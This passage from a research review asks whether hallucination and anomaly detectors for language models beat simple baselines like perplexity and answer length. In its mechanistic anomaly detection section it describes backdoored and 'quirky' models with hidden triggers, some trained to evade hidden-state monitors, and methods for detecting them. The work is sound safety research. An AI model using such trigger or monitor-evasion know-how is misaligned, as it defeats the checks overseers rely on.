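If an answer's mean entropy is higher than the entropy of 70% of normal tokens and its highest entropy is higher than that of 95%, its score is √(0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 0.82.

The table gives the median AUROC over 80 combinations of model and question set, each with up to 500 answers.

| Score | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| Calibrated Entropy Score | 0.653 |
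| Mean token entropy | 0.652 |
| Perplexity | 0.652 |
| Answer length | 0.562 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the full distribution | 0.555 |

The test that uses the full distribution did much worse than the mean and about as well as length. There are two likely reasons. The answers were short, with medians of 4 to 15 tokens depending on the question set, and the test flags unusually low entropy as well as high, although low entropy is usually a good sign.

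Adding the highest entropy helped slightly. CES had a small but statistically significant average advantage over mean entropy, with differences ranging from −0.023 to 0.036. But some of this advantage may be due to selection, because the researchers computed the AUROCs on the same answers they used to estimate F₀, and their formula was the best of 44 variants on the same 80 combinations. A more direct test would compare regressions on mean entropy and length with and without the highest entropy.

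The paper's separate evidence that shape matters doesn't show that shape helps to classify answers. The researchers pooled the tokens from hallucinated answers and from sound ones, subtracted each group's mean, and still found a significant difference between the groups in all 80 cases. But such a difference can appear even when shape is no help. Suppose token entropies follow an exponential distribution, whose lowest value is zero, with a mean of 0.5 in sound answers and 0.6 in hallucinated ones. After subtracting the means, the lowest possible value is −0.5 in the sound group and −0.6 in the hallucinated group, so a large enough sample will show a difference. Yet if the tokens are independent, an answer's mean entropy and number of tokens give all the information that its entropies hold about which group it belongs to.

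Using normal data as a reference doesn't seem to help either. When the researchers replaced half of that data with tokens from hallucinations, the median AUROC stayed at 0.653. F₀ always rises with entropy, so applying it to the mean entropy leaves the ranking of answers almost exactly the same. The reference data mainly affect how CES balances the mean against the maximum.

### Combining scores without fitted weights

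Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2026), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, also calibrate on normal examples, but they combine several existing detectors. For each detector, they compare a new prompt's score with the scores of 1,000 prompts that the model answers reliably. The p-value is

(1 + number of normal prompts that score at least as high)/(1 + number of normal prompts).

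If nine of the 1,000 score at least as high, the p-value is 10/1,001, or about 0.01. The method, which needs no hallucinated examples, then flags a prompt if one p-value is very small or several are fairly small. With seven detectors and a 10% limit on false alarms, it flags a prompt if any p-value is below about 0.0055 or if all seven are below about 0.039. These thresholds ignore a correction for the size of the calibration set.

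On three question sets and four models, the combination's AUROC ranged from 0.002 lower to 0.012 higher than that of the best single detector. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it detected up to 5.6 percentage points more hallucinations. Both comparisons are with whichever detector did best on each test, which a user wouldn't know in advance. Averaged over all the study's tests, the combination scored 0.894, compared with 0.875 for the best single detector and 0.872 for a simple average of the scores.

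All seven detectors measure disagreement or uncertainty across sampled answers, and the main results don't include perplexity or length baselines. The labels also favour such detectors. For two of the question sets, a prompt counts as normal only if at least 18 of 20 sampled answers match the reference by ROUGE-L. Answers that match the same reference tend to match each other, so a prompt with widely varying answers almost automatically counts as hallucinated. The AUROCs of around 0.9 are therefore weak evidence of how well the method would judge a single answer. The reliance on ROUGE-L also makes a length baseline more necessary.

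### Mechanistic anomaly detection

A model can also give an ordinary answer for an unusual reason. An image classifier might label a picture "airplane" because it shows an airplane, or because an attacker trained the classifier to give that label whenever a small checkerboard pattern appears. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, tries to distinguish such cases by checking whether the model's internal process was normal. An answer counts as anomalous because of how the model reached it, so even a correct answer can be anomalous.

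In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a test for this by fine-tuning models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to use a faulty rule when it contained Bob. In one dataset, the model judges whether a sum is correct. Bob's rule accepts a result only if it equals the true sum with the first digit raised by one, so it accepts 23 + 14 = 47. Both characters reject 23 + 14 = 52, Alice because the true sum is 37 and Bob because his rule gives 47.

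The detector measured the Mahalanobis distance between the probe outputs at every layer and those for Alice's easy questions. The researchers tested whether it could distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones, so that question difficulty could not explain the result. With logistic regression probes, the AUROC averaged 0.94 across 11 datasets.

A rule that flags every prompt without the word "Alice" would get a perfect score of 1, so no detector could add anything to it on these data. The rule needs only normal examples, since all of them contain that name. Mallen and colleagues argue that a method no more accurate than existing sources is still useful if its errors are different, but their anomaly test can't show that a detector is useful in this way.

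Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried to fix the problem by using 16 names for each character and giving the detector normal examples with only four of the Alice-like names. All the names in the test were new, so a name's novelty no longer distinguished anomalous examples from normal ones. Detection on Mistral got worse on many of the datasets. The table shows average AUROCs for some of the detectors that used only normal data.

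| Detector | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, hidden states | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor, hidden states | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Local outlier factor, effects of attention heads | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Change in answer when the prompt is reworded | 0.506 | Not listed |

The local outlier factor measures how isolated an example is compared with its nearest neighbours. Attention heads are components that move information between tokens. The attention-head version applies the local outlier factor to estimates of how much each head affects the model's choice between yes and no.

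The detectors' performance varied widely between tasks. On Llama, they averaged 0.932 on addition but only 0.524 on questions about which hemisphere a city is in.

On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.828 when Alice and Bob would give the same answer and 0.790 when they would differ, so it must detect something other than wrong answers. It could be detecting the faulty rule or the model's record of which group a name belongs to, whether or not the model uses that record. In EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2*, the distance between the average hidden states for the two characters largely explained how well detection worked, which fits both explanations. Running the same prompts through the model before fine-tuning would show how much of the difference comes from the names themselves.

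The main results include no text baseline, so the study doesn't show how much hidden states add beyond the prompt's text. Rewording is the only signal in the table that doesn't use the model's internals, and it scored close to chance. In this line of work, "baseline" often means a simpler method that also uses hidden states. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of its new mechanistic methods consistently beat such baselines, which used only activations.

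Johnston and colleagues consider whether different detectors overlap. Across datasets and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97 on hidden states, but only 0.60 when the local outlier factor used attention-head effects. Two detectors can both do well on addition and badly on hemispheres while failing on different examples, so we can't tell from these correlations whether one is redundant.

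The researchers also combined the hidden states with the attention-head effects and found no improvement. They joined the two sets of features before computing an anomaly score, so thousands of activations could have outweighed a few dozen head effects. Computing a separate score for each set and running a regression on the two scores might still have found a gain.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid using hidden states because an attacker can train a model to keep them looking normal. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how each change affects the model's loss on a new input and on a set of trusted examples. If the losses rise and fall together, the model probably handles the new input the same way as the trusted ones, so they treat a low average correlation as a sign of an anomaly.

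The method had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on language models with several kinds of hidden trigger, including models trained to evade hidden-state detectors. The researchers describe it as a decorrelated signal that can complement existing methods, but the main comparisons test each score separately. Input perplexity would be a useful baseline, since some triggers are rare phrases, and so would the variance of the loss under the same weight changes. Keenan and colleagues note that this variance tends to be higher for anomalies, and they use correlations partly to keep it from dominating the score.

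### Unfamiliar inputs and time series

Out-of-distribution detectors try to identify inputs that differ from the data a model was trained on. In 2016, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed a baseline that flags an input when the model's highest output probability is low. *How is BERT surprised?* cites a 2021 study by Podolskiy and colleagues, which found that the Mahalanobis distance did better than this kind of score in language models. Benchmarks such as OpenOOD rank many detectors on the same datasets, but a ranking doesn't measure what a detector adds beyond the output probability.

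Research on detecting anomalies in time series, such as a machine's sensor readings, shows that a scoring rule can give high scores to detectors that add nothing. Many studies used "point adjustment", which counts a whole anomalous stretch as caught if the detector flags any moment in it. Suppose a recording has 9,000 normal moments and five anomalous stretches of 200 moments each. A detector that flags 2% of moments at random has a 98% chance of catching each stretch. Its F1 is about 0.91 with point adjustment and 0.03 without it. Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that random scores could rival the best published detectors under this rule.

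Sarfraz and colleagues reported in 2024 that simple methods, including principal component analysis, could match or beat deep-learning detectors on common time-series benchmarks. Such methods are therefore worth including as baselines, though combining them with deep-learning detectors could still improve results. For language models, there seems to be no published study that fits simple baselines with and without an anomaly detector and reports the difference.

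## Counting how often detectors add nothing

None of the studies described so far reports what share of published detectors add nothing beyond simple baselines. To calculate that share, someone would have to decide which detectors to count, which baseline to use, how large an improvement must be to matter, and how to treat inconclusive results.

The answer can depend on whether we count detectors or results, and on which baseline we use. Testing semantic entropy on 17 datasets and four models produces 68 results, so counting results would let one benchmark outweigh dozens of papers. Phillips and colleagues' probe improved on log-probability but not, on average, on semantic entropy.

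With a margin of 0.02, the interval readings described earlier have three main outcomes: the detector adds enough to matter, it adds too little, or the result is unresolved. Unresolved results need their own category. If a survey found 10 detectors that add enough, 10 that add too little and 80 that are unresolved, dropping the unresolved ones would suggest that half of detectors fail, and counting them as failures would suggest that 90% do.

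### How many detectors beat perplexity

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It covers 17 datasets, including factual questions, summaries, mathematics, code and tool use. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters generated the answers, GPT-4o-mini labeled them, and all 17 detectors were run on the same answers. One of the detectors is perplexity, which leaves 16 to compare with it. Of those, seven are fitted to training data and nine are not.

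| Model | Average AUROC of perplexity | Untrained detectors above it (of 9) | Trained detectors above it (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.648 | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.686 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.664 | 6 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.732 | 0 | 4 |

Detectors beat perplexity in 22 of the 64 comparisons. In a smaller test on Llama-3.3-70B, with seven datasets, they beat it in five of 16 comparisons. Semantic entropy had a lower average than perplexity on all five models. It also took 444 seconds per 100 answers on Llama-3.2-3B, while perplexity took 4.5 seconds.

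These figures show how often a detector beats a baseline, not how often it adds to one. The comparison also favours trained detectors. Only three detectors beat perplexity on all four main models, and all three were probes trained on labelled answers from the same datasets, while perplexity was a single raw score. One of these probes, SAPLMA, beat perplexity by 0.05 to 0.11. A classifier trained on several log-probability statistics might close much of that gap, as one did in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests on HaluBench.

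The number of detectors ahead of perplexity also varies between datasets, from 3 to 14 on Qwen3-8B. It reached 14 on three datasets, where perplexity scored only 0.51 to 0.59. One of these was HotpotQA, where nearly all the scores are multiples of 1/64, so the test set probably had only 64 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The smaller class would then have at most eight answers.

Some aspects of how the benchmark was run and scored also make the count less reliable. Li and colleagues used the test labels to decide whether a high or a low score indicates an error, so no detector scores below 0.5. On one coding dataset with 33 test programs, a useless detector would average about 0.59 under this rule. For Qwen3-8B, the detector length-normalised entropy has exactly the same score as perplexity on 13 of the 17 datasets, probably because the software uses the answer's own log-probability when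 it lacks those of the samples. Another detector, HaloScope, has the same score for both of the smaller Llama models on nine datasets, which independent runs would be very unlikely to produce.

### The baselines in recent detector papers

Four papers from 2026 illustrate how developers of new hallucination detectors choose their baselines. The papers are a convenience sample, and the table covers only the main comparison in each.

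*TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) measures entropy at every layer of a model. *TDGNet* (Hemmat, Torr and colleagues, 2026) tracks how the links between tokens change as a diffusion language model revises its answer. *CHORD* trains a detector on some language models and tests it on others. *BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) trains decision trees on 31 features, most of them from repeated sampling.

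| Paper | Entropy or perplexity baseline | Baseline fitted | Length baseline | Baseline combined with detector | Interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, TriLens | Both | No | No | No | No |
| Hemmat and colleagues, TDGNet | Both | Not stated | No | No | No |
| *CHORD* | Perplexity and semantic entropy | No | No | No | No |
| Bera and colleagues, BEACON | Token and semantic entropy | No | No | Token entropy is one of the 31 features | No |

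All four papers compare detectors with the kind of baseline a buyer would want, but none of these comparisons measures what the detector adds to that baseline.

TriLens could have measured this easily. It uses the logit lens, which turns the vector at any layer into a distribution over next words, as if that layer were the last. At the real last layer, this gives the model's ordinary output distribution, so one of TriLens's 84 to 126 numbers is ordinary token entropy. A regression on that number alone would have been a suitable baseline.

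The researchers combined TriLens with a signal that measures how predictions change between layers, and AUROC changed by less than 0.001 on average. They didn't combine it with perplexity, but perplexity scored between 0.53 and 0.75 while TriLens scored between 0.81 and 0.94, so TriLens almost certainly adds to raw perplexity. It is less clear what TriLens adds to a text classifier, because one of its four datasets is HaluEval, where such a classifier can be almost perfect.

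CHORD averages between 0.79 and 0.83 on six target models from the Llama and Qwen families, compared with 0.64 to 0.67 for perplexity. It also improves on ordinary probes, which fell to about 0.5 when moved to a new model. But a statistic such as the lowest log-probability in an answer means much the same in every model, so a classifier trained on such statistics might transfer well too. That classifier would be a stronger baseline than raw perplexity.

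TDGNet has smaller leads, averaging 0.68 on one model and 0.73 on another, compared with 0.65 and 0.69 for the best baselines. Hemmat and colleagues point out that a diffusion model can't directly compute an answer's probability in one pass, so perplexity isn't a baseline that takes little computation for these models.

BEACON also reports a large lead, with an AUROC of 0.812 compared with 0.544 for token entropy and 0.595 for semantic entropy. Much of this lead could come from recognising which dataset a question belongs to. The paper gives the size and error rate of each of its seven datasets, and the error rates range from 27% to 85%. Based on those figures, scoring each answer by its dataset's error rate would give an AUROC of about 0.78 without using the answer.

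Bera and colleagues standardise each feature within its dataset, which removes differences in averages between datasets. But a feature with only a few possible values, such as entropy over groups of five samples, then takes a different set of values in each dataset, and decision trees could use those values to identify the dataset. When they trained and tested within single datasets, AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.75, although these classifiers also had less training data.

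The BEACON paper contains one comparison close to a nested test. A version with four features scored 0.780 and the full version scored 0.789, so the other 27 features added about 0.009. The paper also gives a confidence interval, from 0.763 to 0.825, but it is for the AUROC of one training run, not the lead over a baseline.

Other detectors need different baselines. In *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model lists criteria for judging an answer, weights them and scores the answer on each. The obvious baseline is to ask the same model for a single score. The baseline should also include answer length, because the researchers train the judge to match a measure of text similarity to a reference answer, and such measures can depend on length.

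Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, group sparse-autoencoder features into 270 clusters and use the clusters' activity to detect hallucination, sycophancy and other failures. Because these features are computed from hidden states, the detector needs to outperform an ordinary probe as well as token entropy. For sycophancy, it must also outperform word counts, which reached an AUROC of 0.97 in one of Baez and colleagues' tests.

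### The direct tests so far

The next table collects the tests from earlier sections that combined a detector with a simpler baseline and gave a numerical result. Where Kirin tried several baselines on the same questions, the table lists the strongest. Increments are in AUROC unless marked otherwise. A dash marks a row with only a point estimate, which isn't enough for a verdict.

| Study | Detector and task | Baseline | Increment | 95% interval | Verdict at 0.02 |
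|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabriel and Wang | Sampling, short answers | First-token entropy | 0.021 | – | – |
| *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* | Phrase counts, three question sets | Log-probability | 0.008 to 0.139 (accuracy) | – | – |
| Itkin | Entailment and outside-model features, RAGTruth | Text features | 0.017 | – | – |
| Itkin | Attention features, open models | 33 output features | 0.047 | – | – |
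| Itkin | Hidden states, Mistral-7B | 33 output features | −0.040 | – | – |
| Phillips and colleagues | Error probe, trivia and medicine | Log-probability | 0.088 | – | – |
| Phillips and colleagues | Error probe, trivia and medicine | Semantic entropy | −0.005 | – | – |
| Subhnil and colleagues | Error probe, mathematics, 4B model | Eleven text features | 0.037 | 0.034 to 0.040 | Adds |
| Subhnil and colleagues | Error probe, mathematics, 8B model | Eleven text features | 0.041 | 0.037 to 0.045 | Adds |
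| Kirin | Error probe, GSM8K, text before the final answer | Length and token confidence | 0.066 | 0.021 to 0.112 | Adds |
| Kirin | Error probe, GSM8K, first 96 tokens | Token confidence and question facts | 0.059 | −0.039 to 0.156 | Unresolved |
| Kirin | Error probe, 680 logic questions | Length, token confidence and difficulty | 0.106 | – | – |
| Kirin | Error probe, 599 logic questions | Length, token confidence and difficulty | 0.032 | −0.031 to 0.098 | Unresolved |
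| Kirin | Error probe, logic, first 48 tokens | Token confidence | 0.243 | 0.129 to 0.365 | Adds |
| Kirin | Error probe, harder logic, first 48 tokens | Token confidence and question facts | 0.053 | −0.006 to 0.109 | Unresolved |
| Mishra and colleagues | Confidence-shift probe, physics | Nine simple measures | 0.067 | −0.001 to 0.137 | Unresolved |
| Kirin | Early probe, withholding logic answers | Answer features, question facts and agreement | −0.0004 (error rate) | −0.0014 to 0.0005 | Adds too little |
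| Kirin | Early probe, withholding GSM8K answers | Answer features, question facts and agreement | 0.0004 (error rate) | −0.0003 to 0.0010 | Adds too little |
| *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* | Lie probe, one hidden layer | Text and log-probabilities | 0.13 | – | – |
| Gao | Probe for high-stakes prompts | Word-based classifier | 0.017 | – | – |

Ten of the table's 20 rows have an interval. In four of these the detector adds enough to matter, in two it adds too little, and four are unresolved. The AUROC margin doesn't apply to the two rows that report error rates. Their intervals include reductions of at most 1.4 errors per 1,000 accepted answers, which few companies would pay for. The table has no anomaly detectors because none of the studies described earlier combined one with simple baselines and measured the gain.

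The positive verdicts depend on weak baselines. Subhnil and colleagues left out token probabilities and problem difficulty. Kirin's largest increment, 0.243, was over a baseline barely better than chance. The GSM8K test had faulty labels. None of the four positive tests included every baseline in the minimum set for an error probe.

The count also depends on the margin. With the 0.05 margin that Subhnil and colleagues chose, only one of the ten results would still count as adding enough.

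The choice of measure can matter even more. At a strict threshold, Gao's probe raised the share of high-stakes prompts caught by 26 percentage points, although its increment of 0.017 on another measure looks too small to count.

### Why the count isn't a rate

Detectors added too little in two of the ten tests, but the true rate could be far from a fifth. Even if the tests were independent and randomly chosen, this result would be consistent with any rate from 3% to 56%. The tests are neither, since seven come from Kirin's study, two from Subhnil and colleagues, and one from Mishra and colleagues. All three studies used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and three of Kirin's tests use questions from GSM8K. The ten tests cover only error probes and one closely related probe, so they don't measure how often sampling methods or lie probes add too little.

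Published tests may also be skewed both for and against detectors, and the two biases needn't cancel out. Developers have a reason to publish a new detector when it does well and to drop it when it doesn't. Researchers who check other people's detectors are more likely to get attention if they find that those detectors fail. One striking negative finding is Hussain and Kantarcioglu's report of near-chance scores on RAGTruth, although it compares detectors with chance and not with a baseline.

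### What a proper survey would do

A survey could collect the papers from a fixed list of conferences in one year, keep those that propose a detector, and draw a random sample. It would need about 100 detectors to estimate the share that add nothing to within 10 percentage points. The researchers would register the sampling method, the margin, the baselines and the rules for each verdict before looking at any results.

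The researchers would then need each detector's score for every test answer, along with the answer and its label, because a published AUROC isn't enough to fit nested models. If developers don't release scores, the researchers could run the detector themselves. They should also report how many detectors they couldn't test, since developers may be more willing to share scores that look good.

Every detector would be compared with the same baselines: answer length, fitted token-probability features, facts about the question and a trained text classifier. Sampling methods would also be compared with word overlap between samples. Each test would need about 500 cases in the smaller class to have a good chance of detecting an increment of 0.02. Li and colleagues have already built software that runs many detectors on the same answers, so adding nested models to it would be a practical first step.

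Counting verdicts would waste information, because a small study can be unresolved and still provide some evidence. A random-effects model uses all the results. It assumes that the true increments vary between tasks around a mean μ with a standard deviation τ, and weights each measured increment by

1/(SE² + τ²),

where SE is its standard error. The weighting matters because the studies differ so much in size. Kirin's test on harder logic questions has a standard error of about 0.03, and Subhnil and colleagues' test on the 4B model has one of about 0.0015. If the true increment were the same everywhere, the larger test would deserve 400 times the weight. If increments vary between tasks with a τ of 0.02, it deserves only about three times as much, because even a very precise result describes only one task.

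If the true increments follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ across tasks, the share of tasks on which a detector adds less than a margin m is Φ((m − μ)/τ). With a μ of 0.03, a τ of 0.02 and a margin of 0.02, the detector adds enough to matter on average but falls short on 31% of tasks. The survey should report τ as well as the mean, and estimate both separately for sampling methods, error probes, lie probes and anomaly detectors. Results from the same detector are not independent, so the model should also include a term for differences between detectors.
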